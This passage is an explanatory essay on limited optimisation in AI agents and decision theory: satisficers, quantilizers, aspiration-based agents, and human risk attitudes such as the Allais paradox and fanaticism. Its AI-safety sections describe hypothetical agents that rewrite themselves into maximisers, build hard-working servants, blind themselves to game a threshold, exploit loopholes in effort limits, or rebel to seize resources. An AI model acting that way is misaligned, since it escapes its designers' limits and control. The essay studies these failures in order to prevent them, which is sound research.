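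Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself can reach its threshold very easily by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A maximiser therefore gives at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers. If a good strategy is complicated, the satisficer may find it easier to rewrite itself and leave the strategy to the maximiser. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers, unless someone programs them very carefully not to rewrite themselves in this way.

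Some readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already expects to reach its threshold. Armstrong replied that it may not reach the threshold without changing. A commenter called BruceyB then gave an example, which Armstrong added to his post.

A satisficer can have reason to become a maximiser. Suppose Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show where the host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected result is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the show.

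The problem arises because Sally judges each decision separately. If she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. Some decision theorists recommend choosing this way, which they call updateless decision theory. It makes Sally act like a maximiser on this show, because only the best plan reaches her threshold. If her threshold were 8.5, either plan would reach it.

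Capping the utilities at 9 also removes the agent's reason to change, since ten paperclips would then be worth no more than nine. Its expected utility would be 8.5 whatever it did. But an agent that maximised this capped utility would already be a maximiser, as Armstrong pointed out to a reader who suggested the cap.

The example shows that a satisficer can have a reason to become a maximiser when its threshold is hard to reach. When the threshold is easy to reach, the satisficer is indifferent to becoming one, so the title of Armstrong's post overstates the case.

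Yudkowsky thinks satisficing is still dangerous, because an agent that accepts any good-enough plan may accept an extreme one. If a plan with a 95% chance of producing a pink car is acceptable, so is one with a 99.999999% chance, even if it uses up most of the galaxy. He describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing. A reflectively stable agent would choose to go on choosing in the same way, but a satisficer may approve of maximising just as much, so it could become a maximiser.

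A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it breaks ties. A maximiser rarely faces an exact tie, but a satisficer faces one whenever several plans are good enough. If it considers ordinary plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably behave well on an easy task, but on a hard task all the ordinary plans may fall short.

Two repairs don't work well. A designer could require the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold again. Armstrong points out that the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expectation could never fall without new information. A designer could also set thresholds for many goals at once, in the hope that a plan that satisfies hundreds of human concerns won't harm the rest. Armstrong answers that the old argument still applies if the goals are combined into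 a single measure, the smallest surplus over any of the thresholds. He is right about self-rewriting, but he doesn't address the point made by the reader who proposed the idea, that each added goal makes it harder for a harmful plan to pass.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a rule that limits extreme plans directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a blog post announcing her work, calls it a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer chooses as follows:

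1. It starts with a reference distribution, which gives each action a probability. This could be how likely a person would be to take the action.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a total probability of q, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If q is 1, the agent discards nothing and imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes close to always taking the best action the distribution contains.

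Suppose a hospital's quantilizer uses a q of 0.01, and the best 1% of the treatment plans doctors might choose all cure at least 99.9% of patients. The agent is no more likely to pick a plan that cures 99.95% than an equally common one that cures 99.9%. If the best 1% started at 99.92%, the agent would never pick the plan that cures 99.9%. A small improvement matters only if it moves a plan into the top 1%. Because this cut-off depends on rank, it needs no unit of utility, whereas a fixed cut-off can stop working when the utility scale changes.

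The main attraction of the rule is a guarantee about costs that the utility function leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of an action in the reference distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the distribution and scales it up to a total of 1, so no probability grows by a factor of more than 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this and builds on it. If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, and no cost is below zero, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

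Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the reference distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 100 times that of the people it imitates.

If human water-carriers flood the workshop once in a million jobs, the quantilizer will flood it at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every plan that causes a flood is in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, and will flood the workshop every time if the best plan causes a flood. The quantilizer's limit rises with the human flood rate, so if people flood the workshop once in 100 jobs, the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing.

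Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected utility. This is because an agent that may multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q does best by giving the full increase to the best action, then to the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

### What a quantilizer gives up

A quantilizer performs less well than a maximiser. Suppose the expected utilities of the actions in the reference distribution follow a bell curve. The table gives the average expected utility of the quantilizer's choices, in standard deviations above the average human choice.

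| q | Average gain over imitation | Highest possible multiple of the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing the output of a generative model, a system trained to produce text or actions like those in its data, brings only a small gain for the loss of safety. Lowering q from 0.01 to one in a million less than doubles the gain but makes the guarantee 10,000 times weaker. Training a bigger model for longer would probably improve results more.

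The guarantee also depends on what the designers left out of the reward. Carey treats true performance as the sum of the reward they wrote down and an implicit reward they didn't. He assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well on the implicit part on average. Taylor's guarantee holds if an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better. If actions can also be much better than they look, enormous benefits may cancel out enormous harms in the human average. A quantilizer could then keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones, so only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximising has the best guarantee.

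In *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that only imitation is safe for fully general, autonomous tasks, because even ordinary actions can have complex effects far into the future. He is more hopeful about narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough, but says this needs experiments.

His own experiments used three simulated tasks in which the written reward was misleading. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but received a reward for moving right, and in another, a hopping robot received a reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Learners trained to maximise these rewards stayed on the right-hand hill, fell over and trapped the ball, respectively.

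The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 also did much better than a plain imitator, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball. The experiments were small and the quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule, but the results suggest that most of the benefit can come from copying people rather than from picking the best of what people do.

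A more recent theoretical result supports limited optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent whose reward function contains only a modest amount of information about what its designers want. If the agent is capable enough and maximises this reward, the outcome is catastrophic, and worse than if the agent had followed a baseline policy chosen without the reward. But if a soft constraint keeps the agent close to the baseline, it can do better than the baseline. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and the result doesn't help a designer who doesn't know how much optimisation is too much.

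### When choices repeat

MIRI's post acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a dangerous plan has five steps, and a person would take the dangerous action at each step 1% of the time. A person would then complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts. If each dangerous action has the highest expected utility at its step, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 that chooses afresh every time will take all five and so complete the plan with certainty. At each step it is 100 times as likely as a person to take the dangerous action, which the guarantee allows, but over five steps this makes it ten billion times as likely to complete the plan.

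The agent could quantilize over whole plans instead. The factor of 100 would then apply only once, and the chance of completing the dangerous plan would be at most one in 100 million. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so comparing them soon becomes impractical.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, found a partial solution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes, the standard model of a series of choices in which each action affects what happens next. Kosoy's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in this setting. But the approach generalises a version of repeated quantilizing that assumes the costs are independent. The five-step plan violates that kind of assumption because each step is harmless without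 the others.

### Aiming for a range

A satisficer has a lower limit on expected utility but no upper one, so an extreme plan is always acceptable. In 2017 Armstrong proposed agents that would aim to keep their expected utility within a range and so would not become maximisers. If the range is 0.8 to 0.9 and a maximiser would get 0.999, an agent that became a maximiser would overshoot its range.

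A reader asked whether such an agent would gather endless resources so that its chance of staying in the range rose from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong answered that it would not need to. The requirement concerns expected utility, which already accounts for the chance that a sensor is faulty or a calculation is wrong. If that doubt lowers the expected utility from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent is still in the range. The doubt therefore gives the agent no reason to keep checking, which is an advantage over the broom.

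Armstrong also saw how the design fails. The agent could toss a weighted coin to follow an extreme plan 85% of the time and otherwise do nothing, which would give it an expected utility of about 0.85, as required. He concluded that the agent is no better than a satisficer in this respect.

The design is also unstable. Once the coin has landed in favour of the extreme plan, the agent's expected utility is 0.999, which is too high, so it no longer wants to go through with the plan. Before the toss, it would want to prevent itself from changing its mind later. The agent may avoid information for the same reason. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and could watch a video that shows whether the claim is true. If its confidence is already in that range, it should not watch the video.

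*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) deals with the change of mind by having the agent adjust its target as it goes. Suppose Mickey wants the broom to bring ten litres of water on average. It will make two trips, and on each it can take a pail of three, six or eight litres.

1. The broom works backwards from the end to find out what is feasible. One trip can bring 3 to 8 litres, so two can bring 6 to 16, and ten is possible.
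2. It picks an action that keeps the target within reach. If it takes the three-litre pail first, it needs seven more litres, which is between 3 and 8.
3. No pail holds seven litres, so it mixes two actions. It tosses a fair coin between the six-litre and the eight-litre pail, which gives seven on average.

The coin toss leaves the broom with nine or eleven litres. If an action's result is uncertain because the broom might spill some water, the broom sets a new target for each possible result so that the new targets average out to the old one. After a spill, it can aim for a lower total as long as it aims for a higher one when nothing spills. The broom remembers its current target, so it has no reason to regret the coin toss afterwards.

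The published algorithm does this for several measures at once, so the target is a region, which Dima and colleagues call an aspiration set. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each limits both the number of pieces of fruit and the total price. The agent never combines the measures into one score. It chooses one candidate action freely and others that would correct for it in different directions, then picks among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected results inside the region. Within that limit, it makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible. Dima and colleagues prove that this works if the agent has a correct model of its environment, the number of states is finite and no state recurs.

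An upper limit on success would be perverse in some tasks. If the target for the hospital were a cure rate between 99.85% and 99.92%, the agent could use the new procedure only by mixing it with something worse, and some patients would stay ill for no reason. A sensible designer would set a lower limit on cures and upper limits on things like cost and time. The agent could then choose either procedure, just as a satisficer could, but not a plan that broke the other limits. This improves on a bare threshold, but it brings back Mickey's original problem, because there is no limit on any harm the designer left out of the measures.

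The guarantee also covers only the average. The broom could average ten litres by using the smallest pail for both trips 60% of the time and the largest for both trips 40% of the time. It would then bring either six litres or sixteen, and sixteen might flood the workshop. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's freedom of choice to avoid such plans. A maximiser usually has only one best plan, but many plans meet a target, so a designer can add safety criteria that favour the more cautious ones. The agent's safety then depends largely on those criteria.

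### The dispute about robust laziness

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any of this would survive in a very capable AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they consider the proposal to make AIs too lazy to take over the world. They argue that a lazy person is less safe than he seems, because given the chance he might create a much harder-working servant to do everything for him. Even someone who stops when the job is done might find building the servant just as easy as doing the job. A shorter version, *Can we just make it lazy?*, says in technical terms that satisficing AIs are not "a stable equilibrium".

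This repeats Armstrong's argument with a servant in place of a rewritten self, and like his, it shows that a lazy agent might build a maximiser, not that it must. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether training could make an AI lazy. Developers shape a modern AI system by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could produce a chatbot that talks and acts as if it were lazy, and even turns down some offers of a hard-working helper. They imagine a huge international project that trains an AI on problems designed to penalise it for trying too hard. They predict that the resulting laziness would be superficial and would fail once developers had pushed the AI to the point where it could cure cancer.

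Their main reason is that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing it a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of past research rather than a theorem. The history of satisficing gives it some support, since each simple version either turned out to be a maximiser or allowed for one. They add that companies would not want lazy AIs, because hard-working ones make more money.

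MIRI's post about quantilizers contains what may be the best reply to the argument about the servant. Building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing a task to a maximiser is very unlikely under the reference distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it. For example, if people would hand over one task in a million, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would hand over at most one in 10,000, however useful the maximiser would be. The rule that sets this limit takes only a few lines to write down, so mildness need not be complicated.

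The reply has weaknesses. If people routinely hand their work to powerful software, delegation is not bizarre, and the limit does little to prevent it. A series of ordinary steps could also add up to building a maximiser, as in the five-step plan. Finally, gradient descent may not find a rule that is simple for a person to write down.

Researchers who work on aspiration-based agents propose that developers write the decision rule by hand instead of training it by gradient descent, and use learning only for the agent's model of the world. Developers could then inspect the rule and would not have to hope that training had produced it. This answers the worry about surface patches, but only for systems built this way. It is unclear whether such systems could compete with ones that learn everything. The agent could also still build a separate maximiser unless its safety criteria ruled that out.

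Minimising effort is a form of maximising, so an agent with an added rule to minimise the total effort that it and anything it builds put into the task will look for any loophole in the definition of effort. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about agents that try to have a low impact on the world. He would want such an agent to get its impact fairly low and then stop trying to reduce it further, so the limit on impact needs mild optimisation too.

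Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *Risk-Averse AIs* that we instead give AIs something to lose by paying them for their work and letting them spend the money largely as they like. An AI that rebelled and failed would forfeit all future payments. But this could be astronomically expensive if the AI's utility is linear in resources. If such an AI had a 1% chance of seizing enough to make 10^30 paperclips, it would rebel unless its pay were worth at least 10^28 paperclips.

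A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. If its utility for x paperclips were x/(x + 1,000,000), its utility could never exceed 1, so a 1% chance of a successful rebellion would be worth at most 0.01. Pay worth about 10,100 paperclips would give it the same utility. This kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, as one of the proposal's authors confirms in the comments at Forethought. The AI would still take every small improvement that had no downside, but it would have a strong reason not to gamble its pay on a rebellion. One worry raised in the proposal is that AIs might reason their way out of being risk-averse.

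## Human choices and the theories that let small differences go

A maximiser values an extra percentage point in the chance of winning a prize the same whether it takes the chance from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%. Most people do not choose this way. Some philosophers think people have good reason not to, and others think that any agent should ignore a probability once it is small enough.

### The last percentage point

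In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of choices that have been a problem for expected-utility theory ever since. In the usual retelling, the prizes are $1 million and $5 million.

| Option | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because 10% and 11% seem about the same and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of k. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10k, so k is less than 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10k > 0.11, so k is more than 1.1.

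Moving from A to B and moving from C to D both shift ten percentage points of probability from $1 million to $5 million, and one point from $1 million to nothing. People who make only the second move refuse to give up a percentage point when it lowers their chance of winning from 100% to 99%, but accept the same loss when it lowers their chance from 11% to 10%.

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), put a version with smaller sums to 72 students and academics. The first choice was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. A typical family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. Of the respondents, 82% chose the certain sum. The second choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the larger prize, although it was one percentage point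 less likely. Most respondents, 61%, made both of these choices.

The prizes were imaginary, which might have affected the choices. But in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that the same pattern was the most common one among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, a tenth of whom received real winnings. They also found it in 53% of 156 money managers, who chose between imaginary bets on the Dow Jones index.

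Another of the 1979 questions is closer to the hospital example, in which a new procedure raises the cure rate from 99.9% to 99.95%. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they found it hard to decide whether insuring some property was worth the premium. An insurer then offers a new policy at half the premium. If the property is damaged, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and the insurer covers the loss. Otherwise the insurer refunds the half-premium and the customer bears the loss. An expected-utility maximiser with diminishing marginal utility of money would buy this policy, but 80% of the students turned it down.

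Kahneman and Tversky conclude that people value reducing a risk from p to p/2 less than reducing it from p/2 to zero. The new procedure halves a 1-in-1,000 risk without removing it, so it is the kind of reduction people value less.

### Overweighting and rounding off

Tversky and Kahneman explain such choices by supposing that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a gamble that offers a single prize with probability p, the weight on the prize is

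w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. To estimate γ, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure sums. The median for gains was 0.61, which produces a curve that is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between, so equal rises in probability can change the weight by very different amounts.

| Chance of a gain | Weight before | Weight after | Rise in weight ÷ rise in probability |
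|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50.05% | 0.4206 | 0.4209 | 0.5 |
| 99.9% to 99.95% | 0.977 | 0.985 | 16 |
| 99.95% to 100% | 0.985 | 1 | 31 |

On this model, people overweight the hospital's improvement about 16 times. Removing the last 0.05% of risk would count for almost twice as much as that improvement, which fits the answers about insurance. Patients might instead think of a failed treatment as a loss, rather than a cure as a gain. With the median weighting parameter for losses, 0.69, the weight on a failure would fall from 0.0084 to 0.0052, about six times the fall in its probability.

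These figures extrapolate the formula beyond the evidence for it. The formula fits the students' choices well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them.

Their earlier theory also included this neglect, as people in it simplify their options before comparing them. EconPort, an economics teaching site, gives the example of a 49% chance to win 51, which people are likely to see as an even chance to win 50. People are also likely to discard extremely unlikely outcomes. Someone who discards a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure in effect rounds a 99.9% chance of success up to 100%.

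A patient who rounds both cure rates up to 100% sees no difference between the procedures. One who rounds up only the new rate gives the improvement a weight of 1 − 0.977 = 0.023, or about 47 times its probability. One who rounds neither gives it a weight 16 times its probability. People therefore sometimes ignore a small improvement and sometimes care about it far more than a maximiser would.

Prizes can also distract people from small differences in probability. When Kahneman and Tversky offered 66 people either a 90% chance of 3,000 pounds or a 45% chance of 6,000, 86% took the more likely prize. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% took the larger prize. In both questions, one prize was twice as likely and the other twice as large, so an expected-utility maximiser would have made the same choice both times.

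### A rational preference for certainty

People may be making mistakes in these experiments. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees, and has proposed a theory under which it can be rational to care more about the last percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider her theory the best-defended alternative to the usual account, which explains risk aversion by the shape of the utility function.

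Buchak's agent has a utility function and also a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the next worst, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. With only two outcomes, success with utility s and failure with utility f, the risk-weighted expected utility is

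REU = f + r(p) × (s − f).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of success counts for only a quarter. With a 0–1 utility function, the old procedure is then worth 0.999² = 0.998001 and the new one 0.9995² ≈ 0.999000. The gain is 0.000999, almost twice the 0.0005 it is worth to a maximiser. For the same agent, a rise in the cure rate from 0.1% to 0.15% would be worth only 0.00000125, a 400th of its value to a maximiser.

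This risk function also permits Allais's choices. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Option A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901, so the agent chooses A, the certain $1 million. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent chooses D, the 10% chance of $5 million.

Buchak's agent gives up Independence, but it still prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes, because the risk function r(p) must rise whenever p does. A broom that ranked actions by p² would choose exactly as Soares's broom does, since ranking them by p gives the same order. The risk function changes an agent's choices only when greater certainty requires giving up some utility. In the paperclip example, an agent that lost a millionth of a unit of utility per recount stopped after nine. With r(p) = p² it would make ten, so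 this kind of caution leads to more checking.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of the Bernoulli who proposed logarithmic utility, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea, mainly to keep tiny chances of enormous prizes from determining what an agent should do. In the simplest version, as Kosonen describes it in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the agent assumes that very unlikely outcomes won't happen and then maximises expected utility.

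The effect on the hospital depends on the cut-off. If the agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 500, it regards both procedures as certain to work and has no preference between them. If the cut-off is 1 in 1,500, it ignores the new procedure's 1-in-2,000 failure rate but not the old one's 1-in-1,000 rate, so the improvement looks twice as large as it is. An improvement from 50% to 50.05% counts in full under either cut-off, because this form of discounting ignores small probabilities rather than small differences between them, and neither success nor failure is unlikely here.

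In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen distinguishes naive, lexical, state, stochastic and tail discounting. Naive discounting applies the cut-off to each outcome separately, so it depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. An agent that treated each way as a separate outcome would ignore all of them and see nothing attractive in the offer.

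Tail discounting avoids this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring those at each end whose combined probability is below the cut-off, except to break ties. With a cut-off of 1 in 500, a failed treatment falls into the bottom tail for both procedures, so they tie and the tie-breaker favours the new one. The agent therefore picks the new procedure when nothing else differs, but would give it up to avoid the slightest inconvenience. Similarly, a tail-discounting broom that was 99.9% sure of success would keep fetching water if doing so had no drawback for it, but would stop if each pail had even a slight one.

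As a way of making agents stop, this has some appeal. Its drawback is that small risks add up. Suppose a factory faces 1,000 independent risks in a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage, and a $1 precaution would prevent each one. A maximiser whose utility is linear in money buys every precaution, since each saves $10 in expectation. An agent that considers the risks one at a time and ignores any probability below 1 in 500 buys none of them. The chance that at least one accident happens is

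1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

and the expected damage is $10,000, compared with $1,000 for all the precautions together.

The agent could instead consider the precautions together, and a 63% chance of an accident is far above its cut-off. But it would then need a rule for which risks to group. A driver who ignores the risk of a single journey without a seat belt could group it with the journeys of a day, a year or a lifetime, and the answer will depend on the grouping.

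Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he lists ignoring small chances as one of several mistakes in "moral mathematics". He imagines engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each component of a nuclear reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 components in each, the world would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would again be about 63%.

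Parfit argued that it is also a mistake to ignore effects too small for anyone to perceive. In his example, 1,000 torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current to 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the difference one button makes, but together the torturers cause terrible pain. As with Luce's coffee cups, imperceptible differences add up to a noticeable one. Each torturer could claim to have made nobody noticeably worse off, but Parfit thinks they all act wrongly, and that we should consider what each act does together with the acts of others.

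These arguments are strong when a risk recurs or affects many people. They are weaker against someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk that she will run only once, although even she runs many different risks in a lifetime.

Kosonen also objects that an agent that discounts is open to a money pump, and this objection does not depend on many risks adding up. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of needing an operation and has booked a version that fails once in 100 times. A safer version fails once in 200 times but leaves her with a sore arm.

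If she ignores probabilities below 1 in 500, she prefers her current booking. Her overall chance of a failed operation is 1 in 1,000 with the first version and 1 in 2,000 with the safer one, and she ignores both. But if she learns that she needs the operation, the chances become 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, which she doesn't ignore, so she will pay $10 to switch. She can foresee this, and by her present standards switching would waste $10 and a good arm. So she pays $1 today to make her booking final, although she could have kept it for free by declining to switch.

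She could resolve to keep the first version whatever happens, but she would then have to go into an operation with a 1-in-100 chance of failure after refusing an exchange she wanted. This kind of exploitation results from giving up Independence, and Kosonen concludes in *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) that it undermines the case for discounting.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Parfit also held that when the stakes are very high, no chance is too small to count. Defenders of discounting find this claim the hardest to accept because it leads towards fanaticism.

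Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
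|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

If her utility is proportional to the number of years, each trade multiplies her expected utility by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99. A maximiser would give up some years to avoid the 0.1% loss, but the devil always offers more than enough to make up for it. Since every ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, and a maximiser that takes every trade is almost certain to die that night, though stopping after ten trades would have given it a 99% chance of ten billion years.

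Some unbounded utility functions would have her stop partway down this list. If her utility grew with the logarithm of the years, each trade would add about the same amount of utility. She would stop after roughly 1,000 trades, when that amount no longer made up for losing 0.1% of her expected utility. But the devil could keep her trading by raising his offers faster. For instance, squaring the number of years doubles its logarithm, so a trade that did this would nearly double her expected utility. As long as utility has no upper limit, he can always offer enough years to make the next trade worth taking.

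Buchak's theory doesn't help with this. With r(p) = p², each trade multiplies the weight on success by about 0.998 instead of 0.999, a reduction still far too small to offset ten times as many years. A one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, so a prize has to be a trillion times better than a guaranteed alternative instead of a million times better, and if utility is unbounded, some prize is that good.

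Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility at all. Any theory that ranks such gambles must do one of the following:

- recommend giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough, which they call recklessness;
- allow an agent to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff in order to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability, which they call timidity;
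- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They set aside the last option, though they acknowledge that one could read their arguments as supporting it. That leaves either accepting fanaticism or being timid, through discounting or bounded utility.

### The price of each reply

Discounting small probabilities stops the devil later than one might expect. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, but otherwise maximises expected years, accepts 6,904 trades. By then its chance of getting anything is just above 1 in 1,000, so it has given up a guaranteed year of life for a gamble it will almost surely lose. It refuses the next trade however many years the devil adds, because that trade would lower the probability by about one in a million, taking it below the cut-off. A higher cut-off would stop the agent sooner, but would also make it ignore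 more of the ordinary risks that add up.

Bounded utility works more smoothly. Suppose the utility of x years is x/(x + 100), so that 100 years have a utility of 0.5 and no number of years has a utility above 1. The agent accepts five trades, which give it a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth because the small extra utility of a million years doesn't make up for the additional risk. Kosonen adds that the standard axioms for expected utility typically require utilities to be bounded.

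The ceiling on utility has to be fairly low to prevent choices that look fanatical. If utility reached half its maximum only at 10^30 years of life, the agent would give up a guaranteed billion years for a 1-in-10^18 chance of 10^30. However, a low ceiling is implausible for some goods. The millionth year of a life might add little, but it is harder to believe that saving the millionth person matters less than saving the first.

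Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a machine that has a 10% chance of running, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it so that, when it runs, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people 1% of the time. This looks like a clear improvement. The engineer repeats the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller number by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. An agent whose utility is already near its maximum at 1,000 lives will prefer the original machine, because 10% is more than 9.9%. It must therefore think that at least one change was not an improvement.

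A ceiling can also make faraway events matter in strange ways. If the ceiling applies to the total good in the universe, the more good there has been elsewhere, the less anything here can add. An agent who learned that distant galaxies once contained vast numbers of happy people might have to conclude that ending extreme poverty on Earth would have trivial value.

The idea that such facts should be irrelevant leads to an argument for fanaticism. Kosonen sets it out with an example involving Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light-years away. Suppose someone on Earth can choose either a 10% chance of creating a million happy lives or a separate 0.01% chance of creating 1,000. The first is plainly better. Now suppose that in exactly the circumstances where the first option would succeed, 1,000 happy people will exist on Kepler-186f whatever anyone on Earth does. Counting both planets, the choice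 is between a 10% chance of 1,001,000 lives and a 10.01% chance of 1,000. Anyone who still prefers the first option accepts a slightly lower probability for a much larger payoff. If the same reasoning holds however small the difference in probability, the devil's chain can begin.

But accepting fanaticism also has a drawback. A stranger could ask someone for money and promise to use magic to give them a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If that person thinks there is any chance at all that the stranger can deliver whatever reward he names, he can raise his offer until paying has higher expected utility than refusing.

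Fanatics are also open to a money pump. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and *n* tosses produce 2^n happy lives. The expected number of lives is infinite, since each possible length of the game adds one life to the sum. A fanatic therefore prefers a ticket for the game to any finite result. Suppose she holds a ticket for a slightly better game, which always produces one extra life. Once that game is played, its result will be finite, so she will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game. Foreseeing this, she pays $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, which means she pays to keep a ticket she already has. Kosonen notes that it is debatable whether puzzles with infinitely many outcomes should count against a principle for finite choices.

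Carlsmith calls fanaticism a "red flag" in *On expected utility, part 2* and gives it as one reason for his interest in bounded utility functions. Of the replies here, bounded utility seems the least damaging for an agent with a limited task, since the agent doesn't need to value outcomes far beyond that task. But it doesn't make the agent overlook small improvements. Soares's broom would refuse to give up 0.1% of its chance of filling one cauldron even if the devil offered to fill 10^50,000 others.

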